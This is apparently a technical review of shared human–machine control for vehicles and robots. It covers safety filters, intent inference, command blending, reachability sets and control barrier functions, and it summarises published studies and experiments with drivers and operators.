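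A stronger force would not necessarily help an inattentive driver, who may resist it. In the simulator experiment *Road-departure prevention in an emergency obstacle avoidance situation*, thirty people had to avoid an area marked by pylons without leaving the road. An advisory force significantly changed the torque on the steering wheel but had no significant effect on steering. Choosing when to apply a force, and in which direction, requires information about whether the driver has seen the danger and how they plan to respond.

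## Inferring what the operator intends

A safety filter, like a steering force, could send a car left around an obstacle when the driver was about to go right. The safe set contains both manoeuvres, so the car would stay safe but not do what the driver intended. *A Shared Control Framework for Mobile Robots with Planning-Level Intention Prediction* (2025) similarly argues that earlier shared controllers prevented collisions but could give only limited help because they did not predict what the operator wanted.

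### Each parking space as a task

In *Human-Centered Design for Safe Teleoperation of Connected Vehicles*, Jiang, Gao and colleagues (2020) describe a remote-parking system from KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm. An operator in a control room drives a vehicle into a car park and can choose any free space. Each free space is a separate task, in which the vehicle must enter the car park and stay in it, keep out of occupied spaces, and finish accurately parked in that space.

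Parking requires the vehicle to reach a space as well as avoid collisions, so a safe set alone cannot describe the task. The software therefore works backward from the goal. It first computes the states in which the vehicle is accurately parked and can remain so. It then computes the states within the space from which the vehicle can reach that position, and finally the states outside the space from which it can get in. It also computes sets for staying in the car park and for avoiding each occupied space. A grid calculation is practical because the state has only four coordinates.

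During the drive, the software uses these sets to compute which commands keep each task possible. For free space i, the set Uᵢ contains every combination of steering and acceleration that leaves the vehicle able to park there after the next short time step, even under the worst disturbance.

The operator also chooses how much automation to blend in. The vehicle takes a weighted average of the two commands, as in the first section, but here the operator can change the automation's weight λ at any time. The automation's command follows the quickest route to the space it has inferred. The vehicle then applies a simple rule:

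- If the blended command belongs to at least one of the sets Uᵢ, it passes unchanged.
- Otherwise, the vehicle applies the command in the inferred space's set that is closest to the operator's own command.

The rule guarantees that at least one space stays within reach, but not that it is the one the operator wants.

### How the guess can go wrong

The general framework allows the software to infer the task from the operator's command, but the parking version does not use the command. It assigns a belief of 1 to the space that the vehicle could reach soonest from its present state and 0 to every other space, so the operator can influence the guess only by moving the vehicle. Outside the car park, the guess gives no information about which space the operator wants, because the next stage is to reach the entrance, which is equally far away whichever space that is.

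Suppose the vehicle is approaching a parked car at a fixed speed, with free space A to the left of the parked car and free space B to the right. Steering at least 10° left keeps A reachable, steering at least 10° right keeps B reachable, and any angle in between leads into the parked car. The vehicle could reach A in 4 seconds and B in 5, so the software infers that the operator intends to go to A.

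The operator wants B, uses no blending and steers 8° right. This command would rule out both spaces, so the vehicle applies the nearest command for A, which is 10° left. This changes the steering by 18°, although a 2° change would have kept B possible. The left turn also brings the vehicle closer to A, so the next guess is likely to be A again.

Blending can cause the same error even when the operator's command is safe. If the operator steers 15° right, the automation steers 20° left and λ is 0.5, the blended command is 2.5° left. That command would leave neither space reachable, so it is corrected and the vehicle again turns 10° left. With λ at 0.9, the blended command is 16.5° left. This needs no correction because A is still reachable, but the operator can no longer reach B.

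A wrong guess about the operator's intention does little harm where the safe sets for intentions A and B overlap, because one command can serve both, but it causes a conflict where the sets are disjoint. A designer could therefore map the states with disjoint sets before anyone drives the vehicle. Experiments usually detect conflict only after it has happened. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026), for example, measures it from opposing steering torques of driver and automation above a threshold of 0.2 N·m.

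### Two users and a model car

Jiang and colleagues tested the system with two licensed drivers, one of whom had used it before. Both drove a one-tenth-scale vehicle from a control room, using a steering wheel, pedals and video from a forward-facing camera. A 5G link carried the video and commands. The filter ran on the vehicle, so its check did not have to wait for the link.

A new user and an experienced user each parked with and without the automation's help, and both parked safely in their chosen space. They were slower than the fully automated vehicle, and the new user driving without help was the slowest. Both used more automation in the middle and at the end of the task, and the experienced user also began with full automation. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated the system 4 and 5 for being intuitive and 5 and 6 for feeling in control, and both rated it 6 for feeling safe.

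The test shows that the calculation can run on a small vehicle while a person drives it. The filter was active in both conditions, so the test cannot measure how much it improved safety. Jiang and colleagues do not report how often the inferred space matched the intended one. They call the results preliminary and plan a richer inference method.

### Inferring the goal from commands and gaze

One alternative is to use the operator's commands as evidence. Ahlberg and Dimarogonas estimate an unknown task this way in *Mixed-Initiative Control Synthesis*, another paper from KTH. A common method starts with a probability for each goal and multiplies it by how likely the latest command would be if the operator had that goal. The software then rescales the probabilities so they add up to 1.

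In the parking example, A and B could each start with a probability of 50%. If an operator who wants B is three times as likely to turn right as one who wants A, one right turn raises B to 75% and a second raises it to 90%. The method can still be wrong, since a driver may swing right to make room for a left turn. *I See What You Want* (2026) points out that the same action can serve different goals.

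*Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks* (Genua, Tabasso and colleagues, 2026) combines commands with gaze to guess the operator's goal, because people tend to look at what they are about to pick up. The controller also uses the uncertainty of the guess to set the operator's share of control. It measures uncertainty as entropy, scaled to be 1 when all goals are equally likely and 0 when one is certain. With two goals at 75% and 25%, the operator's share would be 0.81. At 90% and 10%, it would be 0.47.

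Twenty people used this controller to pick items from a crowded container with a robot arm, taking 4.4 seconds per item on average. They took 24.7 seconds with a controller that weighted possible targets by distance, and its assistance sometimes pulled the arm toward the wrong object. The parking system could have the same problem because it also relies on closeness, though measured in time. Participants took 11.2 seconds with a third controller, which was given the correct target in advance but helped only near it. They felt about equally in control with the first and third controllers.

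The new controller took an average of 2.6 seconds to reach 90% confidence in the target. A car at 20 m/s travels 52 m in that time, so a filter with the same delay could act too late. The robot also had a fixed list of six possible goals, and the researchers have not yet tested how much using gaze improves on using commands alone.

An operator may have a goal that is not on the list. In *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks*, Fu, Xu and colleagues (2026) have a language model propose new goals as the scene changes. The software compares the operator's joystick movement with the movement that would serve each goal. If none of these movements points even roughly the same way as the operator's, the software returns full control to the operator. It helps only when one goal has a probability above 80%, and even then the automation's weight is 0.1.

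Of the 12 people who tested this method, 11 preferred it to the alternatives. They completed tasks about as quickly as with direct control but spent less time operating the joystick. Users of a rival method said it "kept interrupting by predicting the wrong goal". A weight of 0.1 makes a wrong guess easy to override, but it would also reduce a car's emergency braking from 6 to 0.6 m/s². Help toward a goal can be this gentle only if a separate filter handles safety.

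Showing the guess to the operator can also reduce errors. In *What Is My Robot Thinking?* (2026), Belsare, Karimi and colleagues kept the inference and control methods fixed and changed only what 25 users of a robot arm saw or heard. When the robot showed or named the object it had inferred, its guess matched the intended object significantly more of the time and changed less often. Users could notice a wrong guess and steer more clearly toward their goal. Showing the probabilities of all the candidates did not significantly improve either measure further.

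Communicating the automation's intent to the operator may matter most when the operator changes goals. When goals changed during the task in *Shared Autonomy Assisted by Impedance-Driven Anisotropic Guidance Field* (2026), assistance that did not communicate its intent failed to reduce disagreement with the operator, and in one scenario it did worse than no assistance.

### Fitting the assumed range to recorded driving

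A designer may know the operator's goal but not how the operator will pursue it. A calculation that accounts for every physically possible action quickly becomes too conservative. For example, Volvo's City Safety system computed everywhere the car could reach in the next half second and checked for obstacles there. It worked only at low speeds, because at higher speeds the region became so large that the system would have intervened too often.

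In *Robust, Informative Human-in-the-Loop Predictions via Empirical Reachable Sets* (2017), Driggs-Campbell, Dong and colleagues replace the full region with one based on recorded driving. They first sort the recordings by what the driver was doing, such as staying in lane or changing lanes, and shift them to a common starting point. An optimisation program then finds the smallest region that contains a chosen share of the recorded paths. If the share is 90%, the program can leave out the 10% of paths that widen the region most.

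Ten drivers made a total of 1,000 lane changes in simulated traffic. They used the turn signal to mark when they decided to change lane, and a classifier learned to recognise this decision from the surrounding traffic. The table shows how many new paths stayed entirely inside the predicted region, and how much smaller this region was than a general one based only on the car's speed.

| Recorded paths kept | Staying in lane: new paths inside | Staying in lane: reduction in area | Changing lane: new paths inside | Changing lane: reduction in area |
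|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 98% | 64% | 84% | 11% |
| 90% | 72% | 72% | 68% | 43% |
| 70% | 53% | 84% | 66% | 62% |
| 50% | 31% | 91% | 48% | 75% |

For lane changes, reducing the share of recorded paths that the region had to contain from 90% to 70% made the region much smaller and lowered accuracy by only two percentage points. But a region that contained 90% of the recorded paths contained only about 70% of new ones, likely because the program fits the region as tightly as possible to the recordings. The classifier can also mistake what the driver is doing. Even the widest region missed 16% of new lane changes, so a safety guarantee that relied on it would often not apply.

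*Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees* (2026) corrects the fit by using a second batch of recordings to set the width of the reachable set. New paths then stay inside the set with at least a stated probability, provided they come from the same conditions as the recordings. This may no longer hold once a new assistance system changes how people drive.

An empirical reachable set predicts where the vehicle will go, but a safe-set calculation needs a range of operator inputs. *A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Framework for Predicting and Analyzing Human Motion* (2019) makes a similar trade-off with inputs by keeping only the actions with a high enough probability under a model of the person and treating them all as equally possible. In *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions* (2022), the reachable set also depends on confidence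 in that model, so the software can update the set in real time.

Suppose recorded operators of the double integrator never push harder than 2.5 m/s², and 90% of their pushes stay within 2 m/s². Lowering the assumed limit from 2.5 to 2 m/s² raises the safe share of the constraint set from 42% to 60%, but the guarantee then doesn't cover the hardest 10% of pushes.

Recordings can also show how often a conflict will occur. If 70 of 100 recorded drivers brake later than the car's control barrier function would, the automation will brake before the driver in about 70% of similar approaches. The recordings do not show whether those drivers misjudged the distance or preferred to brake later.

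### Learning what an overseer believes is safe

People may step in because they misjudge what the machine can do. Suppose an overseer believes the car can brake at only 4 m/s². At 20 m/s, the overseer thinks it must start braking 50 m from the wall. A filter that uses the true value of 6 m/s² could wait until 33.3 m. For the 0.83 seconds in between, the car is safe but looks unsafe to the overseer, who may intervene needlessly.

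McPherson, Scobee and colleagues (2018), in *Modeling Supervisor Safe Sets for Improving Collaboration in Human-Robot Teams*, try to learn the overseer's safe set from the overseer's interventions. They assume that the overseer has a mental model of the machine and steps in when the value function for that model falls to a certain level, with some random variation. Their algorithm searches a range of models and picks the one whose value function is closest to a single level across the interventions.

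For example, an overseer might intervene at a gap of 12.5 m when the car travels at 10 m/s and at 50 m when it travels at 20 m/s. With the true brakes, the values at these points are 4.2 m and 16.7 m, so the points lie on different level sets. With brakes of 4 m/s², both values are zero, so this model fits the overseer's interventions better.

The automation then acts at the boundary of the learned set, which makes its behaviour easier to interpret. An overseer who sees the car pass 50 m without braking can conclude that the car has not detected the wall.

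Twelve people took part in the experiment, which used simulated vehicles with a fixed speed and a limited turning rate. They first drove a vehicle for a minute, then watched vehicles approach obstacles and chose when to intervene. The algorithm used these choices to learn a set for each person.

In the main task, each participant supervised teams of vehicles crossing a screen with ten obstacles. A vehicle failed to detect an obstacle 20% of the time, and the participant had to remove that obstacle before the vehicle hit it. Removing an obstacle lost the participant half as many points as a crash, and a new one then appeared elsewhere, so clearing the screen was not a good strategy. Removing an obstacle was needless if all nearby vehicles had detected it and would have avoided it.

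| Set used by the vehicles | Needless interventions per trial | Compared with the true set | Predicted by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| True safe set | 12.54 | 100% | 100% |
| Learned set | 7.31 | 58% | 55% |
| True dynamics, obstacle size doubled | 4.68 | 37% | 29% |

The learned set led to significantly fewer needless interventions than the true set (p = 0.0328). The predictions in the last column are based on the participants' first round of choices, made before they supervised any team. They are close to the observed results, which is direct evidence that a safe set fitted to a person can predict where that person will intervene.

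With the learned set, the vehicles turn at the person's average intervention level. About half of the person's interventions come earlier than that, so about half should remain. Turning sooner would prevent more interventions but lengthen the vehicles' routes.

Doubling the obstacle size worked at least as well as learning a set for each person. The difference was not significant, and participants showed no clear preference. The learned set allowed shorter detours for 9 of the 11 people in the analysis, but they may have cared more about knowing when to intervene. Trust ratings also did not improve significantly over the true set (p = 0.21). The experiment therefore supports acting before the true boundary is reached, but not the extra work of fitting the boundary to each person.

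The participants removed obstacles and did not steer the vehicles, so the results may not apply to a driver who shares control of the steering. The method also assumes that every intervention reflects a judgement about safety. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people supervised a simulated robot as it learned to handle objects, and they tended to take over when it was making little progress. An algorithm that treated these takeovers as safety judgements would learn boundaries where there was no danger.

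Another limitation, which Scobee notes in *Approaches to Safety in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020), is that interventions reveal the person's boundary only when the machine is already doing something the person considers unsafe. Scobee instead infers the person's constraints from successful demonstrations.

McPherson and colleagues also assume that people are at least as cautious as the true safe set requires, and they excluded participants whose learned sets were less cautious. A real driver may be less cautious. For example, a driver going 20 m/s who wrongly believes the brakes provide 8 m/s² would wait until 25 m from the wall to brake, which is too late to stop. The learned set then predicts the conflict correctly, but the automation must not adopt it.

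## Changing the operator's command near the boundary

A driver who overestimates the brakes and waits until 25 m from the wall to use them will crash unless the automation changes the command before then. The safe set shows which commands would still prevent the crash. Designers must still decide when the automation should step in, how strongly, and how closely it should follow what the driver is already doing, and they mostly use four kinds of rule to do so.

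| Method | Input | Rule | Output | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last-resort filter | State | Do nothing while the value function is positive, then apply the safest command | Either the operator's command or the automation's | The takeover is abrupt and ignores what the operator is doing |
| Weighted blending | Both commands and a weight | Take the weighted average | A compromise | The average of two safe commands can be unsafe |
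| Minimal-change filter | State and operator's command | Find the nearest command that meets a safety condition | The operator's command with the smallest sufficient change | It judges only the next step, so it can steer toward a route the operator does not want |
| Predictive control within safe envelopes | State, operator's command and a forecast of the road | Plan several seconds ahead, close to the operator's command and inside the envelopes | The first step of the plan | The plan can be too short, or can exceed an envelope at a penalty |

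### Two filters for the braking car

If a driver holds 20 m/s, the last-resort filter does nothing until the gap is 33.3 m, then brakes at the full 6 m/s². No safe filter gives the driver more freedom, but this one has no safety margin. If it checks the state 30 times per second, the car travels 0.67 m between checks, so it can be just inside the boundary at one check and 0.67 m outside it at the next. Full braking from there still ends in an impact at 2.8 m/s.

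The minimal-change filter starts earlier and more gently. It uses the control barrier function

h = d − v²/(2·6)

which equals the value function V while the car approaches the wall. Let u be the car's acceleration, negative when it brakes. The gap shrinks by v metres per second, and the braking distance changes by v·u/6, so h changes at the rate −v − v·u/6. The filter lets h fall no faster than γh, where the designer chooses γ:

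−v − v·u/6 ≥ −γh

Solving for u gives the highest acceleration the filter permits:

u ≤ 6(γh/v − 1)

With a single pedal, the permitted command closest to the driver's is the lower of this limit and the acceleration the driver commands. The table shows how hard each filter brakes if the driver is coasting at 20 m/s when the car reaches the given gap.

| Gap | Last-resort filter | Minimal change, γ = 1 per second | Minimal change, γ = 2 per second |
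|---|---|---|---|
| 60 m | None | None | None |
| 50 m | None | 1 m/s² | None |
| 40 m | None | 4 m/s² | 2 m/s² |
| 35 m | None | 5.5 m/s² | 5 m/s² |
| 33.3 m | 6 m/s² | 6 m/s² | 6 m/s² |

If a driver holds a steady speed, the filter starts braking 1/γ seconds before the driver would reach the boundary, whatever the speed. With γ = 1 per second, the deceleration rises from zero to 3.5 m/s² after one second and 4.8 m/s² after two. The last-resort filter would do nothing for that first second, then immediately brake at 6 m/s². With a very large γ, the two filters are almost identical.

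The minimal-change filter can also restrain a driver who is not yet close enough to need braking. At 60 m and γ = 1 per second, it limits acceleration to 2 m/s². A driver who keeps pressing the accelerator will never reach the wall or come to a complete stop. One metre away, the filter still permits a speed of about 1 m/s.

Inside the safe set, h is never negative, so the limit never requires more than the available 6 m/s². A machine with several controls must solve a small optimisation problem at every step to find the nearest permitted command. *Control Barrier Functions* (2019), an overview of the theory, applies this approach to car safety systems and to robots that walk across stepping stones.

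### Why a compromise can be unsafe

Blending the coasting driver's command with full braking gives the same result as the minimal-change filter if the automation's weight λ changes with the state as λ = 1 − γh/v. With γ = 1 per second, λ is 1/6 at 50 m and 2/3 at 40 m. The even split in the first section failed at 40 m because it braked at only 3 m/s².

A suitable weight exists because the permitted accelerations form one unbroken range. Such a range is convex, meaning that any weighted average of two accelerations in it is also in it. An obstacle that the operator can pass on either side splits the range in two. In the earlier parking example, the vehicle had to steer at least 10° left or at least 10° right to miss a parked car. If the operator steers 12° right and the automation 12° left, both commands are safe, but blending them equally sends the vehicle straight into the parked car. Any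 λ between about 0.08 and 0.92 causes a crash.

*A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (2020) found this failure by searching for situations where a simulated robot arm and its user would perform badly together. Blending caused collisions even when the simulated user acted almost perfectly, because the two inputs sometimes pointed to opposite sides of an obstacle. Linear blending is still one of the most widely used methods, according to *A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions* (2026).

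One remedy is for the controller to consider several of the automation's possible paths. *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments* (2015) proves that linear blending is suboptimal when either the operator or the automation has more than one distinct option. In one of its examples, the operator heads into an obstacle and the automation's top-ranked path is far away, but a slightly worse path passes close to the operator's. Blending uses only the top-ranked path, while a controller that considers both can choose the nearby one, which is safe and closer to what the operator wanted.

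Switching never mixes the two commands, so it avoids the unsafe ones in between. *Synthesis of Provably Correct Autonomy Protocols for Shared Control* (2019) treats switching as the special case of blending in which one side has all the weight. The last-resort filter works this way, but it has a different problem when an obstacle can be passed on either side. At the boundary, it applies the command that its calculation rates highest, even if the operator has already begun an equally good manoeuvre on the other side.

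### A filter that needs no vehicle model at run time

To apply the barrier condition, a filter must predict how each command will change h, which normally requires a model of the vehicle. Oh and colleagues' human-centered safety filter for racing avoids the need for a model by learning a score for each combination of state and command. The score Q(x,u) is the smallest margin the car will ever have if it applies command u for one step and the best commands after that. V(x) is the highest Q available at state x.

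To see what Q measures, suppose the braking car is 40 m from the wall and moving at 20 m/s, so V is 6.7 m, and that each step lasts one second.

| Braking during the next second | Q | Share of V that remains |
|---|---|---|
| None | −13.3 m | None, and a crash is certain |
| 3.8 m/s² | 0 m | 0% |
| 5.3 m/s² | 4.7 m | 70% |
| 6 m/s² | 6.7 m | 100% |

The filter applies the command closest to the driver's that satisfies

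Q(x,u) ≥ γV(x)

where γ is at least 0 and less than 1. It is the share of the value that must remain after each step, so a larger γ makes this filter more cautious, the reverse of γ in the braking formula above. With γ = 0.7, a coasting driver's command would become braking at 5.3 m/s². Inside the safe set, some command always passes, because the best one has a Q equal to V.

At run time the filter only has to look up Q for the commands it is considering, because the learned scores already contain the information a model would supply. Oh and colleagues trained one neural network to estimate Q and another to choose the safest command. Training took 12.8 million steps in a racing simulator, over more than three weeks. The networks receive 133 numbers, including recent speeds, tyre slip, distances to the track edge and the position of the nearest opponent.

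A car that follows a good racing line rarely gets into dangerous situations, so the training software had to create them. It brought the car up to speed, applied random commands or the ones with the lowest Q, sometimes at full throttle, and started training from the resulting states. The scores are specific to the training conditions, which were one car model on one circuit in ideal weather. The software did not treat opponents as adversaries, because overtaking would be impossible if an opponent could swerve into the car at any moment.

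Because Q is only an estimate, Oh and colleagues limited the search to commands on the straight line between the driver's command and the safest one. Searching all possible commands for the nearest acceptable one had not been safe enough. The final version tests 2,000 candidates on that line and applies the acceptable one closest to the driver's command.

The check keeps the filter from choosing an unsafe command between left and right, but following the line can still result in a command on the side the driver didn't choose. If the safest command is to the left of the parked car, the filter can change a driver's command from 8° right to 10° left, as the parking system did.

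The researchers chose γ = 0.7 after trying the filter themselves. They then let an automated driver race for ten minutes with each of ten values from 0 to 0.9. Higher values made the driving smoother but changed the driver's commands more, and 0.7 gave the best balance when they weighted the measures equally.

The effect of γ depends on the length of a step. If the braking car used γ = 0.7 with 30 checks per second, the rate in the simulator, the filter would first slow a coasting driver at 35.6 m, only 0.11 seconds before the last-resort filter would. The racing filter's timing differs because each of its commands changes the steering or pedal position by a small amount, so a large correction takes several steps. Arrows on the screen show the driver the direction and size of each correction. In a simulator study, drivers felt more in control with this filter than with a last-resort filter.

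### Letting the optimiser choose a side

*Minimal Intervention Shared Control with Guaranteed Safety under Non-Convex Constraints* (Chaubey, Verdoja and colleagues, 2025) directly addresses two-sided obstacles. Its constraint-aware assistive controller also searches for the smallest change to the operator's command, but it considers each side of an obstacle separately.

A point lies outside a rectangle if it is to the left, to the right, above or below. Each of these four regions is convex, but their union is not. Before operation, the software computes a controlled invariant set for each region, allowing for any disturbance within a known bound. During operation, the controller finds the command closest to the operator's that puts the next state in at least one of the four sets for every obstacle.

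An on/off variable p for each region turns this choice into a problem that standard optimisation software can solve. If each set consists of the states x with Cx ≤ c, the software requires

Cx − c ≤ M·p

where M is a very large number. With p = 0 the robot must stay in the set, and with p = 1 the requirement is so loose that it has no effect. A second rule says that at most three of the four variables may be 1, so at least one set always applies. The test maze had five rectangles and therefore 20 variables, which allow about a million combinations. In the worst case the solving time grows exponentially with the number of variables, but here the solver needed 1.81 milliseconds per step on average.

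If this controller's safe commands were the same as in the parking example, it would change a command of 8° right to 10° right without having to infer which side the operator wanted. But it could not detect whether the operator's small turn to the right was a mistake.

The method gains speed by excluding some safe states. The robot must always be able to stay in one of the four regions, so it cannot rely on swerving from one region into another at the last moment. For example, a driver at 20 m/s who is 25 m behind a parked car is too close to stop. If the moving car could accelerate sideways at 6 m/s², it could shift 2 m to the side within 16 m and pass. The maximal safe set includes this state if the road beside the parked car is free. The controller's sets exclude it because the moving car cannot stay behind the parked car and is not yet beside it.

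Treating obstacles one at a time can also be a problem because each invariant set guarantees that a suitable command exists for only one region. Two obstacles may require different commands, so the overlap of two controlled invariant sets is not always controlled invariant. This problem is less likely to matter in the maze, where the walls are at right angles and the robot can accelerate independently along each axis.

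Chaubey and colleagues also tried the controller on a real robot arm. A user guided a 19 mm peg through passages 32 mm wide, which left 6.5 mm on each side, or about 3.5 mm after allowing for disturbances. The peg hit nothing in five trials. The controller changed the user's command near walls and at the speed limit, and otherwise followed it almost exactly. The arm moved at no more than 5 cm per second. The method assumes that the machine's motion follows known linear equations, which isn't true of a car near the limit of its grip.

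### Planning within two envelopes

*Safe Driving Envelopes for Path Tracking in Autonomous Vehicles*, by Brown, Funke and colleagues, describes the two envelopes that limit the plans of the Stanford controller described earlier. They adapted both from the version of the controller that shares control with a driver.

The stable handling envelope keeps the car from spinning. It limits the yaw rate r, which is how fast the car turns about its vertical axis, to

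|r| ≤ gμ/v

where g is the acceleration due to gravity and μ is the friction between tyres and road. With μ = 0.75, the limit is 42° per second at 10 m/s and half that at 20 m/s. The envelope also limits sideslip, the angle between where the car points and where it is going, so that the rear tyres do not slide past the angle at which they grip best. For the test car this angle is about 10°. From every state in the envelope, some steering angle keeps the car inside it.

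The environmental envelope keeps the car on the road and away from obstacles. The software samples points along the road ahead and calculates the free space at each, subtracting half the car's width and a buffer. If an obstacle splits this space, the software forms a continuous corridor, or "tube", on each side. It solves a separate convex problem for each tube and uses the plan with the lower objective value, so the plan is never an average of passing left and passing right. The number of tubes can double with each obstacle, so ten obstacles could give 1,024, but Brown and colleagues expect few obstacles within four seconds of normal driving. Their tests had at most one, and the controller solved both problems in less than 10 milliseconds.

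Sampling the road can make a stationary obstacle seem to move. The first ten steps of the plan last 0.01 seconds each, and most later steps last 0.2 seconds. The software enlarges an obstacle to the nearest sample points. Those points shift as the car advances, so the obstacle appears to jump. One step of adjustable length prevents this by keeping the later points fixed to the road.

In simulations of aggressive manoeuvres, Erlien, Funke and Gerdes (2014) found that the two envelopes can conflict. Avoiding an obstacle may require a turn that would make the car slide. In the version for automated cars, the penalty weight is 30,000 for leaving the environmental envelope and 5 for leaving the handling envelope, so the controller would normally risk a slide to avoid a collision. This priority is reasonable because leaving the handling envelope does not always cause a spin. In tests, the car could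 leave it briefly and return.

Brown and colleagues drove an experimental car at 10 m/s toward a hairpin bend that it could not follow at that speed. The controller let the car swing wide to keep it from spinning. In another test, it steered around an obstacle in the middle of a turn. The tests show that the envelopes work on a real car near its limits, but no driver shared the steering. *Safe Stability Envelopes and Shared Control for Active Vehicle Safety* (2024), from the Toyota Research Institute, extends the handling envelope to states in which the car is drifting but can still recover, which brings the envelope closer to the maximal safe set. A full-scale car stayed in a controlled circular drift while the controller intervened only if the car was about to spin or leave the track.

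Stanford's controller changes only the steering. The controller in *Parallel Autonomy in Automated Vehicles*, by Schwarting, Alonso-Mora and colleagues, plans steering and speed together over nearly nine seconds. The paper criticises filters that wait for the boundary and then switch between human and automation. Its controller minimises the difference from the driver's present steering and acceleration, but the weight on this goal falls to 10% of its initial value half a second into the plan and to 1% after one second. After that, the plan mostly aims for smooth progress along the lane, because the controller does not know what the driver will do next.

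The planner surrounds every other vehicle with an ellipse that grows as that vehicle's future position becomes less certain, and the plan has to avoid all the ellipses. The car never crashed in 50 simulated left turns across traffic, even with deliberately dangerous inputs from the driver. Each plan took up to 65 milliseconds to compute, which is fast enough for ten plans per second.

A short plan can accept states from which a crash is unavoidable, as can a reachability calculation that stops too early. The designer can require every plan to end at a standstill, but a two-second plan then limits the braking car to 12 m/s. Requiring the plan to end inside a precomputed safe set avoids both problems.

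### Shifting the steering weight by reachability

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reachability-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance in Human-Machine Shared Control*, return to blending but use the value function to set the automation's weight. They define the value with the opposite sign from this report, so a positive value means a collision is unavoidable. In this report's convention, the weight depends on V, which measures how much room the car has left, and on the ratio Q(x,u)/V(x) for the driver's command, which measures how much of that room the command preserves. Oh and colleagues use the same ratio as a threshold.

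Two S-shaped curves convert these quantities into scores between 0 and 1, s_V and s_Q, and the automation's weight is

λ = max(λ_min, (1 − s_V)(1 − s_Q))

If both scores are 0.1, the automation gets a weight of 0.81. If the car is just as close to the boundary but the driver is responding well, with s_Q at 0.9, the weight falls to 0.09 or the minimum λ_min, whichever is higher. The system blends only the steering and leaves acceleration and braking to the driver.

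Zhao and colleagues learned the value function from more than 300 avoidance manoeuvres by four drivers, expanded to 31 million samples. They then trained the automation in simulation to stay out of the unsafe set, steer smoothly and keep close to the driver's steering. Training enforces the boundary only through a large penalty, although they call it a hard constraint, and the published control rule applies the blended command without checking it first. When the simulated driver responded weakly, the system avoided 93.4% of collisions, compared with 83.7% and 89.2% for two learned controllers that did not use reachability. With a driver who responded well, all three avoided every collision.

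The road test used a full-size electric car on a closed road. At 12.5 m/s and in poor visibility, the system detected an obstacle when its edge was 15 m, or 1.2 seconds, away. Braking to a stop at 6 m/s² would take 13 m, so a driver relying on the brakes would have had less than 0.2 seconds to react. A real driver steered around the obstacle with the system's help. Compared with a controller that judged risk by a distance-based measure, the system kept the car further from the unsafe set. The car also swerved less, so it travelled 4.5 m further in six seconds.

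For the comparison run, the researchers took the driver's inputs from a table based on the run with the new system, so the driver could not react to the comparison controller. In a more urgent test, the system started to help only when a crash was almost inevitable. Neither of the two drivers hit anything with the new system, but one had a slight side-scrape with the comparison controller. The test shows that the calculation works in a real car, where it took at most 8.8 milliseconds, but it is too small to establish a lower crash rate. For the driver who had the scrape, disagreement with the driver's steering was also slightly higher with the new system, at 54.6% against 51.8% on the researchers' scale.

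### Measuring what a controller leaves reachable

Success rates and steering differences depend on the task, so they are a poor basis for comparing a racing filter with a robot arm. Zhou and Hauser, in *CPI*, propose three measures that apply to any shared controller:

- Conservativeness is the share of the states that the machine could reach, and recover from, that the operator can no longer reach with the controller on. It ranges from 0 to 1.
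- Permissiveness is the share of the boundary of the operator's reachable region that leads to states without recovery. It also ranges from 0 to 1.
- Intervention is the average size of the difference between what the operator commands and what the controller does.

Over gaps up to 100 m and speeds up to 30 m/s, a last-resort filter for the braking car has a conservativeness of 0 because it leaves the driver the whole safe set. A filter that assumes braking of only 3 m/s² has a conservativeness of 0.27, and one that also limits the car to 10 km/h has a conservativeness of about 0.88. With no filter, conservativeness is also 0, but permissiveness is high because the driver can enter states from which a crash is certain.

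Zhou and Hauser tested the measures on a simulated cart that balances a pole while the user tells it where to go. One controller used simple feedback, set to respond more or less strongly to the user's command. The other planned ahead and required every plan to end with the cart at rest and the pole upright.

| Controller | Conservativeness | Permissiveness | Intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback, weakest response | 0.586 | 0.061 | 0.36 |
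| Feedback, strongest response | 0.302 | 0.190 | 0.31 |
| Planning 0.5 seconds ahead | 0.994 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Planning 1 second ahead | 0.392 | 0 | 0.31 |
| Planning 2 seconds ahead | 0.071 | 0 | 0.32 |

A stronger feedback response gave the user more freedom but also more ways to fail. Planning further ahead gave more freedom without adding ways to fail, for the same reason that a longer plan lets the braking car go faster. Planning more than one second ahead did not reduce intervention further, because the controller treated the user's command as constant. When the researchers gave it the user's true future commands, intervention fell to 0.24. No real system can have those commands in advance, so this result is an upper limit on what inferring the operator's intent could achieve here.

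The first two measures require knowing which states are reachable with the controller switched on. These are hard to calculate when the controller itself solves an optimisation problem at every step, so Zhou and Hauser estimate them by simulating many random commands. For the cart without a controller, the simulations took about 30 minutes, and the estimate was within 2% of the result of a two-hour Hamilton–Jacobi calculation. They also applied the method to a robot with seven state variables, but had no Hamilton–Jacobi result to check that estimate against.

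The intervention measure combines the size of corrections with how often they occur, so frequent small corrections can give the same score as rare large ones. Oh and colleagues' filter intervened more often than the last-resort filter but made smaller changes. The measure also doesn't distinguish corrections that prevent a crash from those that override a harmless command. The score depends on how the user is assumed to behave, and the inputs for the cart were artificial waves, steps and ramps. Zhou and Hauser point out that real operators learn to predict a controller, and that they can learn where its limits are from an early partial correction.

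## What experiments with drivers and operators found

Only experiments with people can show whether operators prefer frequent small corrections or rare large ones, and how well they drive once the filter is off. Most of the evidence comes from three experiments: one in a racing simulator, one in a simulated maze and one with a real vehicle driven remotely.

### Small corrections or sudden takeovers

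Oh and colleagues compared their minimal-change filter with a last-resort filter and with no filter. They recruited 83 people at their university and split them into groups of 29, 29 and 25 with similar experience. The average participant could drive but had never raced. Both filters used the same learned safety scores, so they differed only in when they intervened and which command they issued.

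Using a racing seat, steering wheel and pedals, each person drove a simulated BMW around the Silverstone circuit, with one slower car to overtake. Everyone drove for five minutes without a filter, then for ten minutes with the filter, if any, assigned to their group, then for five more without one. Before the ten-minute session, the researchers told all participants that they might get help from an AI system, including the 25 who would not. Otherwise, participants with a filter might have rated it better simply because they believed they had help.

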